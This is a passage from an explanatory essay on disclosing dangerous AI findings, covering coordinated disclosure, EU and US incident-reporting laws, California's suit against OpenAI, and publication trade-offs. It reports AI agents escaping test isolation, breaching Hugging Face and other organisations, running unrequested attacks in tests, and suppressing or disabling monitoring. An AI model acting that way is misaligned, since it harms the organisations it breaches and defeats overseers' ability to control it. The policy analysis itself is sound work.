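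Both companies therefore disclosed that the capability existed and how severe they thought it was, but limited who could use it. For Astra, some evidence of severity also came from outside the company. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that UK AISI tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers can take that figure seriously without knowing how the model carried out the attack.

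OpenAI's approach depends on refusals, so a good jailbreak could give an ordinary user some of what the company meant to reserve for testers. Anthropic's approach avoids that problem with the public, who have no access, but it left out software maintainers who weren't in the group and whose products attackers might target next.

Neither approach lasts indefinitely, because other developers catch up. OpenAI gave its own model the critical rating less than five months after Anthropic's announcement. This suggests that defenders should expect a head start of months rather than years, though the models may not have been equally capable, since the two companies measure risk differently.

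### A coordinator for dangerous capabilities

Anthropic chose which defenders would get the head start. O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, had proposed leaving much of that choice to a coordinator, preferably inside the US government. People can use a dual-use capability, such as finding unknown software vulnerabilities, for both protection and serious harm. The proposal draws on interviews with 66 experts and adapts coordinated vulnerability disclosure to cases where the problem is what a model can do.

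It gives people three roles. Finders discover the capability, and may work for the developer, a government or a contractor, or independently. The coordinator receives their reports, decides which ones matter and passes those on to defenders. Defenders are those who can reduce the harm, including government agencies, AI companies, cloud providers and firms that make DNA to order. The public would learn about the capability after defenders had had as much time as possible to respond.

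O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case. Partway through training, a company finds that its model has become much better at attacking the computer systems behind critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA. The agency confirms the result and informs the National Security Council, while the company tightens security around the model. Government agencies and the company then use the model to find vulnerabilities in systems across several industries, so that the systems' owners can patch them. A year later a hostile country has a similar model, but its attacks achieve very little.

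Anthropic later did something similar with Mythos Preview, except that the company, not a government agency, chose the participants. The earlier case ended unusually well because the same skill that finds a vulnerability for an attacker also finds it for a defender. Not every capability helps defenders this way, since a model that helps design a pathogen does not automatically help produce and distribute a vaccine.

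Withholding a finding gives defenders extra time only if attackers don't yet know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. A theft, a leak or the release of an open-weight model could suddenly give them access. If attackers have both the knowledge and the access, the remaining reason to withhold the finding is that publication might attract more attackers.

Companies may also choose not to report because they worry that an agency could leak their trade secrets or damage their reputation. A finder could break the law by confirming some capabilities, for example by making a controlled substance to test a model's instructions. At the time of the proposal, the United States had no clear office for voluntary reports, and contractors often had non-disclosure agreements and no whistleblower protection. O'Brien and colleagues point out that finders who lack a trusted place to report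 may go public too early. A coordinator could therefore reduce dangerous publication as well as speed up the response.

Even a good coordinator could fail in two ways. Its unusually valuable collection of secrets would make it a target for spies. Vague definitions could also lead companies to report everything to avoid blame, and staff would then struggle to find the few serious reports. The interviewees widely agreed that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague.

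### Two flaws and four questions

The cases suggest four questions for anyone deciding what to withhold: how severe the flaw is, who can act on it, whether anyone can fix it, and how likely someone else is to find it. The table applies them to two invented flaws that lead a model to give the same dangerous help.

| Question | Flaw in a hosted model that the developer can fix | Flaw in an open-weight model that nobody can fix |
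|---|---|---|
| How severe is it? | A person with some training gets serious help with a biological weapon. | The same. |
| Who can act? | The developer, on its own servers. | DNA companies, health agencies, hosting companies and developers of future models. |
| Can anyone fix it? | Yes, for every user at once, in about a month. | No. Existing copies will keep the flaw. |
| How likely is rediscovery? | Fairly unlikely within a month, partly because the developer can spot and suspend people who probe for it. | Likely in the long run, because people can test a copy in private for as long as they want. |

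When a flaw is in a hosted model, the finder should tell only the developer until the developer has fixed it. The finder can then publish that the flaw existed, how severe it was and a general account of the method. The model's dangerous answers should still stay private, because people could use information about a weapon even after one chatbot stops providing it.

Waiting for the developer achieves little with the open-weight model, but people outside AI can sometimes block a later step, as the DNA case shows. The finder should give them the details they need, warn developers who might release a similar model, and withhold the method and data from the public. If an outside defence later makes the method harmless, the finder can publish more.

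This advice would change if the flaw produced only insults, because there would be little reason to hide it in either model. If people were already sharing the method online, withholding it would mostly keep it from researchers and the public, though the finder might still avoid advertising it.

Rediscovery is the hardest of the four to estimate. If the chance of rediscovery is 1% a day, there is an even chance that someone else will find the flaw within 69 days. At 0.1% a day, it takes nearly two years to reach an even chance. Two years might be enough to improve DNA screening across an industry, but 69 days probably would not be. Finders tend to have poor evidence about which rate applies, and they may overestimate how hard their discovery was. Atanda and colleagues recount that in 2011, scientists in the United States and the Netherlands independently engineered mutant bird flu viruses.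 Scientific groups often work on the same question at the same time, and many people now test the same few AI models.

### What secrecy costs, and how to limit it

The most immediate problem with withholding a finding is that nobody else can check it. The experts who disagreed about the chatbots' biological advice could at least read some transcripts. If a company or tester withholds everything, the public has to take its word on whether a danger exists. Members of the international network that UK AISI coordinates agree that evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable. But UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what to share and withhold among the questions the members have not settled.

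An independent custodian, such as IBBIS, reduces this problem by letting qualified people see the evidence. It works best when the developer does not choose those people and cannot veto what they say about the overall result. A custodian can be wrong or too cautious, and applicants may have to wait, but a slow check is still better than having no check.

Another drawback is that people can call information hazardous when it is only embarrassing. Bostrom's list makes this easier because it includes an "embarrassment hazard", the risk that a disclosure will hurt someone's feelings or reputation. By that definition, a company with a poor safety record could truthfully say that publishing it would create an information hazard. Atanda and colleagues use a narrower category, the information hazard of concern. The information must be usable for harm with little or no modification, and the potential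 threat must be broad and significant, such as one to public health or national security. Working instructions for a weapon would qualify, but a table of failure rates rarely would.

Bostrom also warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests. He quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who thought that people inside secret programmes come to value secrets as a source of status and power. This is a good reason not to let a developer's own staff make the final decision about withholding. However, avoiding embarrassment can sometimes justify privacy. Bostrom cites a study of the US Federal Reserve which found evidence that publishing detailed transcripts of its meetings discouraged members from voicing dissent. Staff who review a dangerous model might likewise raise fewer doubts if they expected every remark to become public. A company could reasonably keep the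 transcript of such a meeting private but publish its conclusion and whether anyone disagreed.

Findings can also stay secret after the reason for withholding them has gone. A repair may make a method harmless, or someone else may publish it and make secrecy pointless, but withheld material tends to stay withheld because keeping it secret requires no action. Microsoft's arrangement allows declassification when risks subside, which is better than having no provision, but Horvitz's account gives no date on which someone must decide whether they have. A fixed review, perhaps once a year, would fill that gap, and it would be stronger if the material became public unless the reviewers gave a reason to keep it secret. That rule would be too risky for the most dangerous data, such as the design of a pathogen, because a missed meeting could lead to publication. A sensible compromise would be to release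 descriptions and failure rates by default and require an explicit decision to release the data.

Publishing a warning without the method partly reduces each of these drawbacks. The public learns that a problem exists, defenders can ask for details, and the company finds it harder to pretend that nothing has happened. The warning still carries some attention hazard, and trying to hide the method may make it more attractive. How much this matters depends on how specific the warning is. After years of news stories about chatbots and biological weapons, an attacker will probably learn very little from another general statement that some model gave dangerous help. He would learn much more from a warning that names an open-weight model and the task it helps with, so the finder may do better to send that version only to people who can act on it.

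## The case for a legal duty to report to government

In the cases so far, the people who knew about a danger could mostly choose whom to tell. Supporters of mandatory reporting think developers should have to report serious incidents to a government agency by a fixed deadline. The reporting form that Longpre and colleagues propose is voluntary, as is the accord on internal controls and outside auditors that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

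A developer often gains by not reporting an incident. Reporting risks lawsuits and lost customers, while much of the benefit goes to the public and to rivals who can avoid the same mistake. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, OpenAI and other AI companies often disclosed breakouts by their agents weeks or months afterwards, and in some cases only after independent researchers found them.

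Each company also sees only its own incidents. Suppose AI agents at five companies escape from their test environments in the same year because of the same kind of network mistake. Each company might treat its case as a one-off, while an agency with all five reports could see the pattern and warn everyone else. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes this as giving regulators a real-time view of changing risks, but that overstates the speed, since reports may arrive two weeks late. A non-profit could also collect reports, but only a government can compel an unwilling company to submit them.

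Confidential reports can also contain details that would be dangerous to publish. An agency can share a working attack only with the developers, hospitals or infrastructure companies that need to prepare for it. This would be useful when an open-weight model has a flaw that nobody can fix.

### Who must report what, and when

The European Union has two reporting duties. One, in Article 55 of its AI Act, applies to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives more precise deadlines. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies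 comply. Companies that don't sign it must still obey Article 55.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. These periods start when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The first report covers what happened, who suffered harm and what the company is doing about it. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report, including a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

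Article 73 of the same Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The limits are shorter for deaths, disrupted infrastructure and widespread infringements (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*). The provider reports to an authority in the country where the incident occurred, and that authority must take appropriate measures within seven days. The provider must also investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

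California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
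- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The fourth doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. It is also the only one that can apply before any harm occurs.

New York's RAISE Act resembles the California law but has a shorter deadline.

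| | EU, Article 55 and the Code | EU, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of frontier models | Large developers of frontier models |
| Trigger | Death or other serious harm, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a serious cybersecurity breach | Death or other serious harm, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | The four kinds of critical safety incident | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California |
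| Deadline | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 2, 10 or 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Who may read it | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | National authorities and the Commission | The Office of Emergency Services and other parts of government, but not the public | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
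| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Varies by country and supervisor | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force in December 2026? | Yes, though developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply | On paper, but it has almost nothing to apply to | Yes, since 1 January 2026 | No, it starts on 1 January 2027 |

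The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, kept Article 73's start date of 2 August 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk will not apply until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt from the rules unless their makers significantly change the design.

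The fines for breaking Article 73 are also less settled than those for Article 55. Article 73 is not on the Act's list of duties that carry a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, so national governments largely decide the penalty. The July amendments extend fines of that size to any infringement involving a system that the AI Office supervises directly.

In both Europe and California, the law protects the reports from public view, so a parent choosing a chatbot would learn very little from either system. EU officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain in their work. California exempts the reports from public-records requests, but from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary every year.

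### Reports of harm and reports of dangerous test results

None of these duties would have required anyone to report what Relman found, because nobody was hurt and the model had not deceived its developer. A government that receives only incident reports might learn that a model helps with biological weapons only after someone has used such a weapon.

A separate commitment in the EU Code covers test results. By the time a company releases a model, it must send the AI Office a report on the model's risks, including how it ran its evaluations, how the model scored and what safeguards are in place. The report must also link to or cite the work of outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. For its most capable models, the company generally has to update the report at least every six months.

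The company must include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If five of an evaluation's 500 conversations were alarming, a random sample of five would have only about a 5% chance of including at least one of them. The Code partly deals with this by letting the AI Office ask for more random samples. It also requires companies to add any record of an agent's actions that is important for explaining the risk, but this relies on the company to recognise which records are important.

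The EU report is due at release, when the company's own staff may have been using the model for months. SB 53 covers some of this earlier period. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. The summaries are less informative than the EU reports, but officials can receive them before the model is released to the public.

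Near misses are events that could have caused harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts them as incidents, in line with safety research in other fields. Under the Code, a near miss can require a company to update its risk report, and data on near misses may belong in a report about a related incident. But a near miss does not by itself start the deadline period for an incident report.

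These laws also don't require companies to report dangerous users. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). The EU duty might have applied after the deaths, if OpenAI had reason to suspect that its model contributed to them. A different law would be needed to require companies to warn the police before an attack, and it would carry different risks to users' privacy.

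### What the deadlines would have changed in 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It announced this on 21 July (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Hugging Face therefore knew about the attack at least four days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents.

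If OpenAI became aware of its role on 20 July, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July, the Code's five-day deadline on 25 July and California's 15-day deadline on 4 August. OpenAI told the public before any of these dates, so the deadlines would not have sped up disclosure. The longer delay was the week between the end of the attack and OpenAI's discovery, which a reporting deadline doesn't affect.

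It's also uncertain which duties would have applied. The Code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches includes cyberattacks, and act legal reads the Code's obligations as applying throughout a model's life, so it may not have mattered that the models were experimental. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets. That harm involved no death or injury, so the only plausible trigger under SB 53 would have been the one for deception. Officials would have had to decide whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and whether this showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

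The Australian case is less clear. California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI said in October that it had notified affected organisations, but that general statement doesn't show when it discovered this access or when it told the Australian government. A mandatory report would have had to give at least approximate dates for the incident, and the date of the report would have shown how soon OpenAI told officials.

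Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The public learned of the oldest case at least three months after it happened. A reporting deadline could have shortened only the time between Anthropic noticing the breach and disclosing it. If Anthropic knew by May and had told an agency, the agency could have warned OpenAI, before the attack on Hugging Face, about evaluations that reach real computers. If Anthropic discovered the breaches only in late July, a reporting law would have made little difference.

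A reporting law would help most when a company knows about an incident and doesn't disclose it. OpenAI's silence about the dormant German wiki looks like such a case. But nobody seems to have been hurt, and a regulator might not have counted the takeover of an abandoned website as a serious breach. Laws that apply mainly after serious harm could therefore miss the incidents that companies find easiest to hide.

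### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. Reuters describes it as the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks. Bonta claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He also claims that its testing created a public nuisance, which in California means a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. Neither claim is brought directly under SB 53 for failing to file a report.

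In its report of 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that experimental models had bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet, and had compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. The company called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

The state's allegations go much further. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and misled the public about its safety practices. He says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. No court has ruled on these allegations.

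The complaint's most important allegation for the debate about reporting is that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 to the public. Bonta's office had announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September. If true, the allegation suggests that legal powers can bring out information that voluntary disclosure does not.

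IBTimes UK points out, though, that the figure of 80 counts cases OpenAI itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Many may have been minor, and the total doesn't show how many would have met the threshold of any reporting law. OpenAI may also have had good reasons to leave some out of public reports, for example if another organisation was still fixing a vulnerability that the agents had used.

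OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had worked extensively and transparently since July to understand the problem, including by publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening safeguards and creating a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. He also said OpenAI would keep working with the attorney general's office on safety standards for the whole industry. If other labs do face the same challenge, that may help OpenAI in court, but it also strengthens the case for an agency that collects incident reports from all of them.

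The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the return of improperly obtained money, any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The two named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the penalties would come to $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. The state could ask for far more by counting one violation for each consumer it says OpenAI misled, for example. For a company of OpenAI's size, the court orders would probably matter more than the penalties.

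The complaint also mentions an episode resembling the kind of deception that SB 53 requires companies to report. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents did this deceptively, outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. Because SB 53 keeps these reports confidential, the public can't easily check whether a company has filed one.

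### Whether the definitions are too vague

Critics of reporting laws say companies can't obey a duty they can't interpret. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, and its own definition was not meant to be ready for legal use. For example, two competent lawyers could easily disagree about whether a disabled monitor meets the standard of "materially increased catastrophic risk."

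The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. It published a draft for consultation, and Latvia's central bank still listed the guidance as a draft after the Digital Omnibus took effect. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the draft does not address the similar duty in Article 55, and advises companies subject to both duties to align their procedures. Otherwise, a company that builds a high-risk product on its own general-purpose model might send two authorities inconsistent accounts of the same death.

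The European Commission says one aim of Article 73 is to detect risks early. Clearer wording alone wouldn't achieve that, because a company could understand that it must report serious harm and still have no duty to report an escape that caused none.

Some triggers can be both clear and early. A law could, for example, require a report whenever an AI agent enters someone else's computer system without permission. Engineers could often establish this from their logs without estimating the risk of a catastrophe. The rule would cover the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's three breaches and, if the allegation is true, the access to Australian government websites. It would also cover trivial cases, which legislators might allow companies to group in a monthly report. Vagueness is therefore a better reason to rewrite some of the present triggers than to have no duty at all.

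### Whether companies would stop looking

A duty to report that begins when a company discovers an incident gives the company a reason to avoid looking for incidents. It could keep fewer logs, run fewer tests or tell its staff not to write down their suspicions. The California suit may encourage this. OpenAI counted its incidents and gave the number to investigators, and the attorney general then used it against the company, so a rival's lawyers might conclude that it is safer not to count incidents.

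The suit also gives companies a reason to keep looking for incidents, since it alleges that OpenAI failed to monitor its experiments properly. If the state wins on that point, a company that deliberately avoids finding incidents could be liable for its ignorance. The Code also makes it harder for signatories to rely on not knowing, because they must actively look for serious incidents, including in police and media reports, social media and academic research. They must also tell users and others how to report incidents to the company or directly to the authorities.

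Lenient treatment of honest reports would help too. According to the law firm act legal, the Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The firm says it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice. When authorities set fines under Article 99 of the AI Act, they must consider how they learned of an infringement and whether the company reported it.

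The size of the fine also affects whether a company reports an incident. Suppose a company would lose $5 million in business if an incident came out, whether the company reported it or officials discovered it. Staying silent and getting caught would add a fine. Under California's maximum of $1 million for one violation, silence has the lower expected cost unless the chance of getting caught is above 83% (5 ÷ 6). For a company with worldwide turnover of $20 billion, the EU maximum would be $600 million, so reporting has the lower expected cost once that chance is above about 0.8% (5 ÷ 605). Real fines are usually well below the maximum, and executives also care about their reputations, but California's penalty looks too small to persuade a large company to report if it expects to get away with silence.

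Larger fines aren't enough on their own, because they can also give companies more reason not to look for risks. They work best alongside a duty to monitor and protection for employees who report violations. The EU applies its whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI Act, and SB 53 protects certain employees who disclose serious dangers.

### Whether agencies could act on the reports

Reports do little good if nobody has the time or knowledge to read them. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reports that in early 2026 several EU countries had not yet designated the bodies that would enforce the AI Act. The Act requires the Commission to assess by August 2028 whether the AI Office has sufficient powers and resources. California's reports go to an office that usually responds to disasters such as fires and earthquakes.

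The agency's workload would depend heavily on which incidents trigger a report. Suppose ten developers each had 80 reportable incidents a year, and each incident required a first report, two updates and a final report. The agency would receive 3,200 documents a year, or about 13 every working day. Under the present EU and California triggers, the number would probably be far smaller because few incidents cause serious harm. The Code also lets companies combine similar incidents in one report. With a broader trigger, such as unauthorised access by an agent, the agency would learn of problems earlier but need more staff.

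The AI Office can appoint independent experts to evaluate general-purpose models. For the AI systems it supervises directly, it can also charge companies that break the rules for the cost of enforcement. These powers help with investigations but don't provide staff to read routine reports every day. A small agency would have to sort reports by severity and look first for any that another company or a hospital could act on that day.

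Even if officials read a report late, it is a dated record of what the company knew. Investigators could later compare it with the company's public statements, and would not have to rely on the company, after a subpoena, to reconstruct what it knew and when.

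## Does publication help attackers more than defenders?

A tester or developer who finds a flaw has to decide whether to warn the public, and so does an agency that receives a report of one. Publication can teach attackers a method they didn't know, but it can also lead the developer to fix the flaw sooner or help users protect themselves. Which effect is larger depends on the flaw, and most of the available measurements come from ordinary software rather than AI models.

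### What attackers know and what defenders can do

OpenAI delayed the full release of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared misuse. Critics borrowed arguments from computer security, saying that attackers would build such a model anyway and that defenders needed to study it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether these arguments hold outside software and built a framework for deciding when publication makes misuse more or less harmful.

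The framework starts with what attackers would know without the publication. They may discover the information themselves or get it from each other, and if they already have it, publishing does little harm. Researchers sometimes also defend publishing on the grounds that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because every group could make it. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

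Attackers also have to be able to use what they read. Publication most helps people who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to make it themselves, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". How much the finder publishes changes who is in that zone. Anyone can paste a finished jailbreak into a chatbot, while a general description of the same jailbreak mainly helps people who could nearly have written it.

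Publication helps defenders only if it tells them something new, an effective fix exists and the fix can spread. A website's owner can protect every visitor by changing the code once, but locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system, building by building. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility, but publishing was normal in computer security, the field he came from.

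Most of these points favor publishing software vulnerabilities. Vendors can often write a patch within weeks, the patch usually removes the vulnerability completely, and many computers install it automatically. Other people are also fairly likely to find the same vulnerability. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore think there is a reasonable argument for publishing, at least after the vendor has had time to prepare a patch.

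Shevlane and Dafoe are more doubtful that publication helps defenders in AI research than in computer security, because misuse of AI often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals once used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. To "patch" that weakness, people would have to stop trusting familiar voices. Software that detects AI output offers limited protection, since attackers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They consider only the effects on security, so a paper that slightly helped attackers could still be worth publishing for other reasons, such as holding a laboratory to account.

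They were writing about research, and a flaw in a particular model can be easier to deal with. A hosted model is like the website in their comparison, because its developer can fix it for all users at once. An open-weight model is more like the locks, since every copy already in use has to be replaced or fixed separately.

### Evidence from software

Two older studies of ordinary software measured parts of this trade-off. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) used data from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published vulnerability reports, to compare how quickly vendors released patches before and after a vulnerability became public. At any given moment, a vendor that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the vulnerability was public. Vendors also patched more severe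 vulnerabilities faster, and open-source vendors patched faster than others.

If the chance of a patch were the same every week, making it two and a half times as high would cut an average wait of 20 weeks to 8. Real vendors are less regular. The vulnerabilities disclosed early were also not chosen at random, so some of the difference could come from the kinds of vulnerability that became public. Still, the result supports the claim that publicity speeds up repairs.

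In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitraş (2012) looked for attacks that began before the vulnerability they exploited became public. They searched records of files downloaded by 11 million computers for malicious files that exploited known vulnerabilities, and checked when each file first appeared. They found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had previously linked to such attacks. On average, the attacks had gone on for about ten months before the vulnerability was disclosed. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

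Both sides can cite this evidence. Secrecy had not protected the early victims, who didn't know they needed protection, but far more people were attacked once the vulnerabilities were public. The figure of 100,000 is the largest increase, not the average, and it applies to a small group of vulnerabilities that attackers already wanted. Most vulnerabilities are never attacked. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, estimates that attackers have historically exploited about 5–6% of them, according to a Japan Times report relayed in UA.News' *OpenAI model helped identify a vulnerability in PHP*. Damage also doesn't rise in proportion to the number of attempted attacks, because many of them hit computers that are already patched.

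The effect on vendors probably carries over to AI developers, who also have customers and reputations to lose. The audits that named face-analysis companies are weaker evidence of the same effect. The effect on attackers is harder to apply to AI. Exploiting a software vulnerability often takes some skill, whereas a jailbreak may only need to be copied and pasted, so publication could attract more attackers. But a developer that hosts its model can watch for a published prompt and suspend the accounts that use it.

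AI models differ most from conventional software in how they are repaired. A reworded jailbreak may still get past a new filter, so a study that counted the first filter as the fix would overstate how quickly AI companies fix jailbreaks.

### A worked comparison

In a hypothetical example, attackers already know about a flaw in a hosted model and carry out two attacks a week. Without publication, the rate stays the same until the developer fixes the flaw, which stops all the attacks at once. The example also assumes that publication raises the rate immediately and that every attack does equal damage.

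| What the finder does | Attacks per week | Weeks | Total attacks | Assumption that decides the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports privately, with no deadline | 2 | 20 | 40 | The developer is slow without pressure. |
| Publishes immediately, and attacks triple | 6 | 6 | 36 | The fix speeds up more than the attacks do. |
| Publishes immediately, and attacks quadruple | 8 | 6 | 48 | The attacks speed up more than the fix does. |
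| Reports privately, with a deadline | 2 | 8 | 16 | The developer meets the deadline. |
| Keeps an unfixable flaw secret for a year | 2 | 52 | 104 | The method doesn't spread. |
| Publishes an unfixable flaw, and attacks triple | 6 | 52 | 312 | Users can't reduce their exposure. |

Immediate publication leads to fewer attacks than a private report without a deadline only if it shortens the repair time by a larger factor than it raises the attack rate. In this example, the repair time falls from 20 weeks to 6, a factor of about 3.3, so publication would reduce the total number of attacks if it tripled the attack rate but not if it quadrupled it. With the speed-up that Arora and colleagues measured, the fix would take about 8 weeks, and even a tripled rate would produce 48 attacks, compared with 40 under the private report. A finder therefore can't tell whether publication reduces harm just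 from knowing that it speeds up repairs.

The disclosure deadline works best because it makes the developer hurry while the attack rate stays low. If immediate publication tripled that rate, the developer would have to release a fix in less than three weeks for the result to be as good.

The advantage disappears if the developer misses the deadline. Suppose the finder publishes after 8 weeks without a fix, attacks triple, and the developer then takes another 6 weeks. There would be 16 attacks before publication and 36 after, for a total of 52, compared with 40 under a private report with no deadline. If every missed deadline went like this, developers would have to meet more than a third of deadlines for deadlines to reduce attacks on average. A finder could lower that threshold by publishing a warning without the method.

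When no fix is possible, publication can't push the developer to fix the flaw sooner. If publication triples the rate of attacks, users would have to cut their exposure by more than two thirds to be safer than under secrecy. Sometimes they can. For example, a company that learns its AI agent is easy to hijack can switch it off. But people can't protect themselves from a biological weapon by changing chatbots, so protection would have to come from elsewhere, as it did when companies improved their DNA screening.

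The example also assumes that attackers know about the flaw from the start. If they don't, no attacks can follow a private report until someone rediscovers the flaw, so immediate publication looks much worse.

### Why software deadlines are getting shorter

Several companies now expect vulnerabilities in ordinary software to be found quickly, because AI models have become so good at finding them. Google's Project Zero is finding several a week in products where it once found a few a year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026.

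On 16 November 2026 Anthropic announced shorter disclosure deadlines for vulnerabilities that its Claude models find in other people's software. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a deadline of 30 days for critical and high-severity vulnerabilities and 45 days for the rest, or the release of a patch if that comes first. These deadlines apply to vulnerabilities that Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027, and earlier reports keep the 90-day deadline. If attackers are already using a vulnerability, the target is 7 days.

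Anthropic reasons that the old deadline was based on the assumptions that people fixed software at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same bug. It now believes that "neither assumption holds today", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. Models can help write fixes, and if one model can find a bug, someone using another model is increasingly likely to find it too.

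Two vulnerabilities in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, illustrate how different researchers can find the same flaw independently. The PHP Foundation had known about the underlying flaw since 2024 but had not found a way to exploit or fix it. A researcher at the security firm Calif, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, identified an exploitable vulnerability on 11 August 2026, and OpenAI's researchers did so the same day, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* adds that another firm, Wiz, independently discovered and reported both vulnerabilities. Calif and OpenAI were working on the same project, so their same-day discoveries are weak evidence that unconnected researchers find the same flaws, but Wiz's discovery is stronger evidence.

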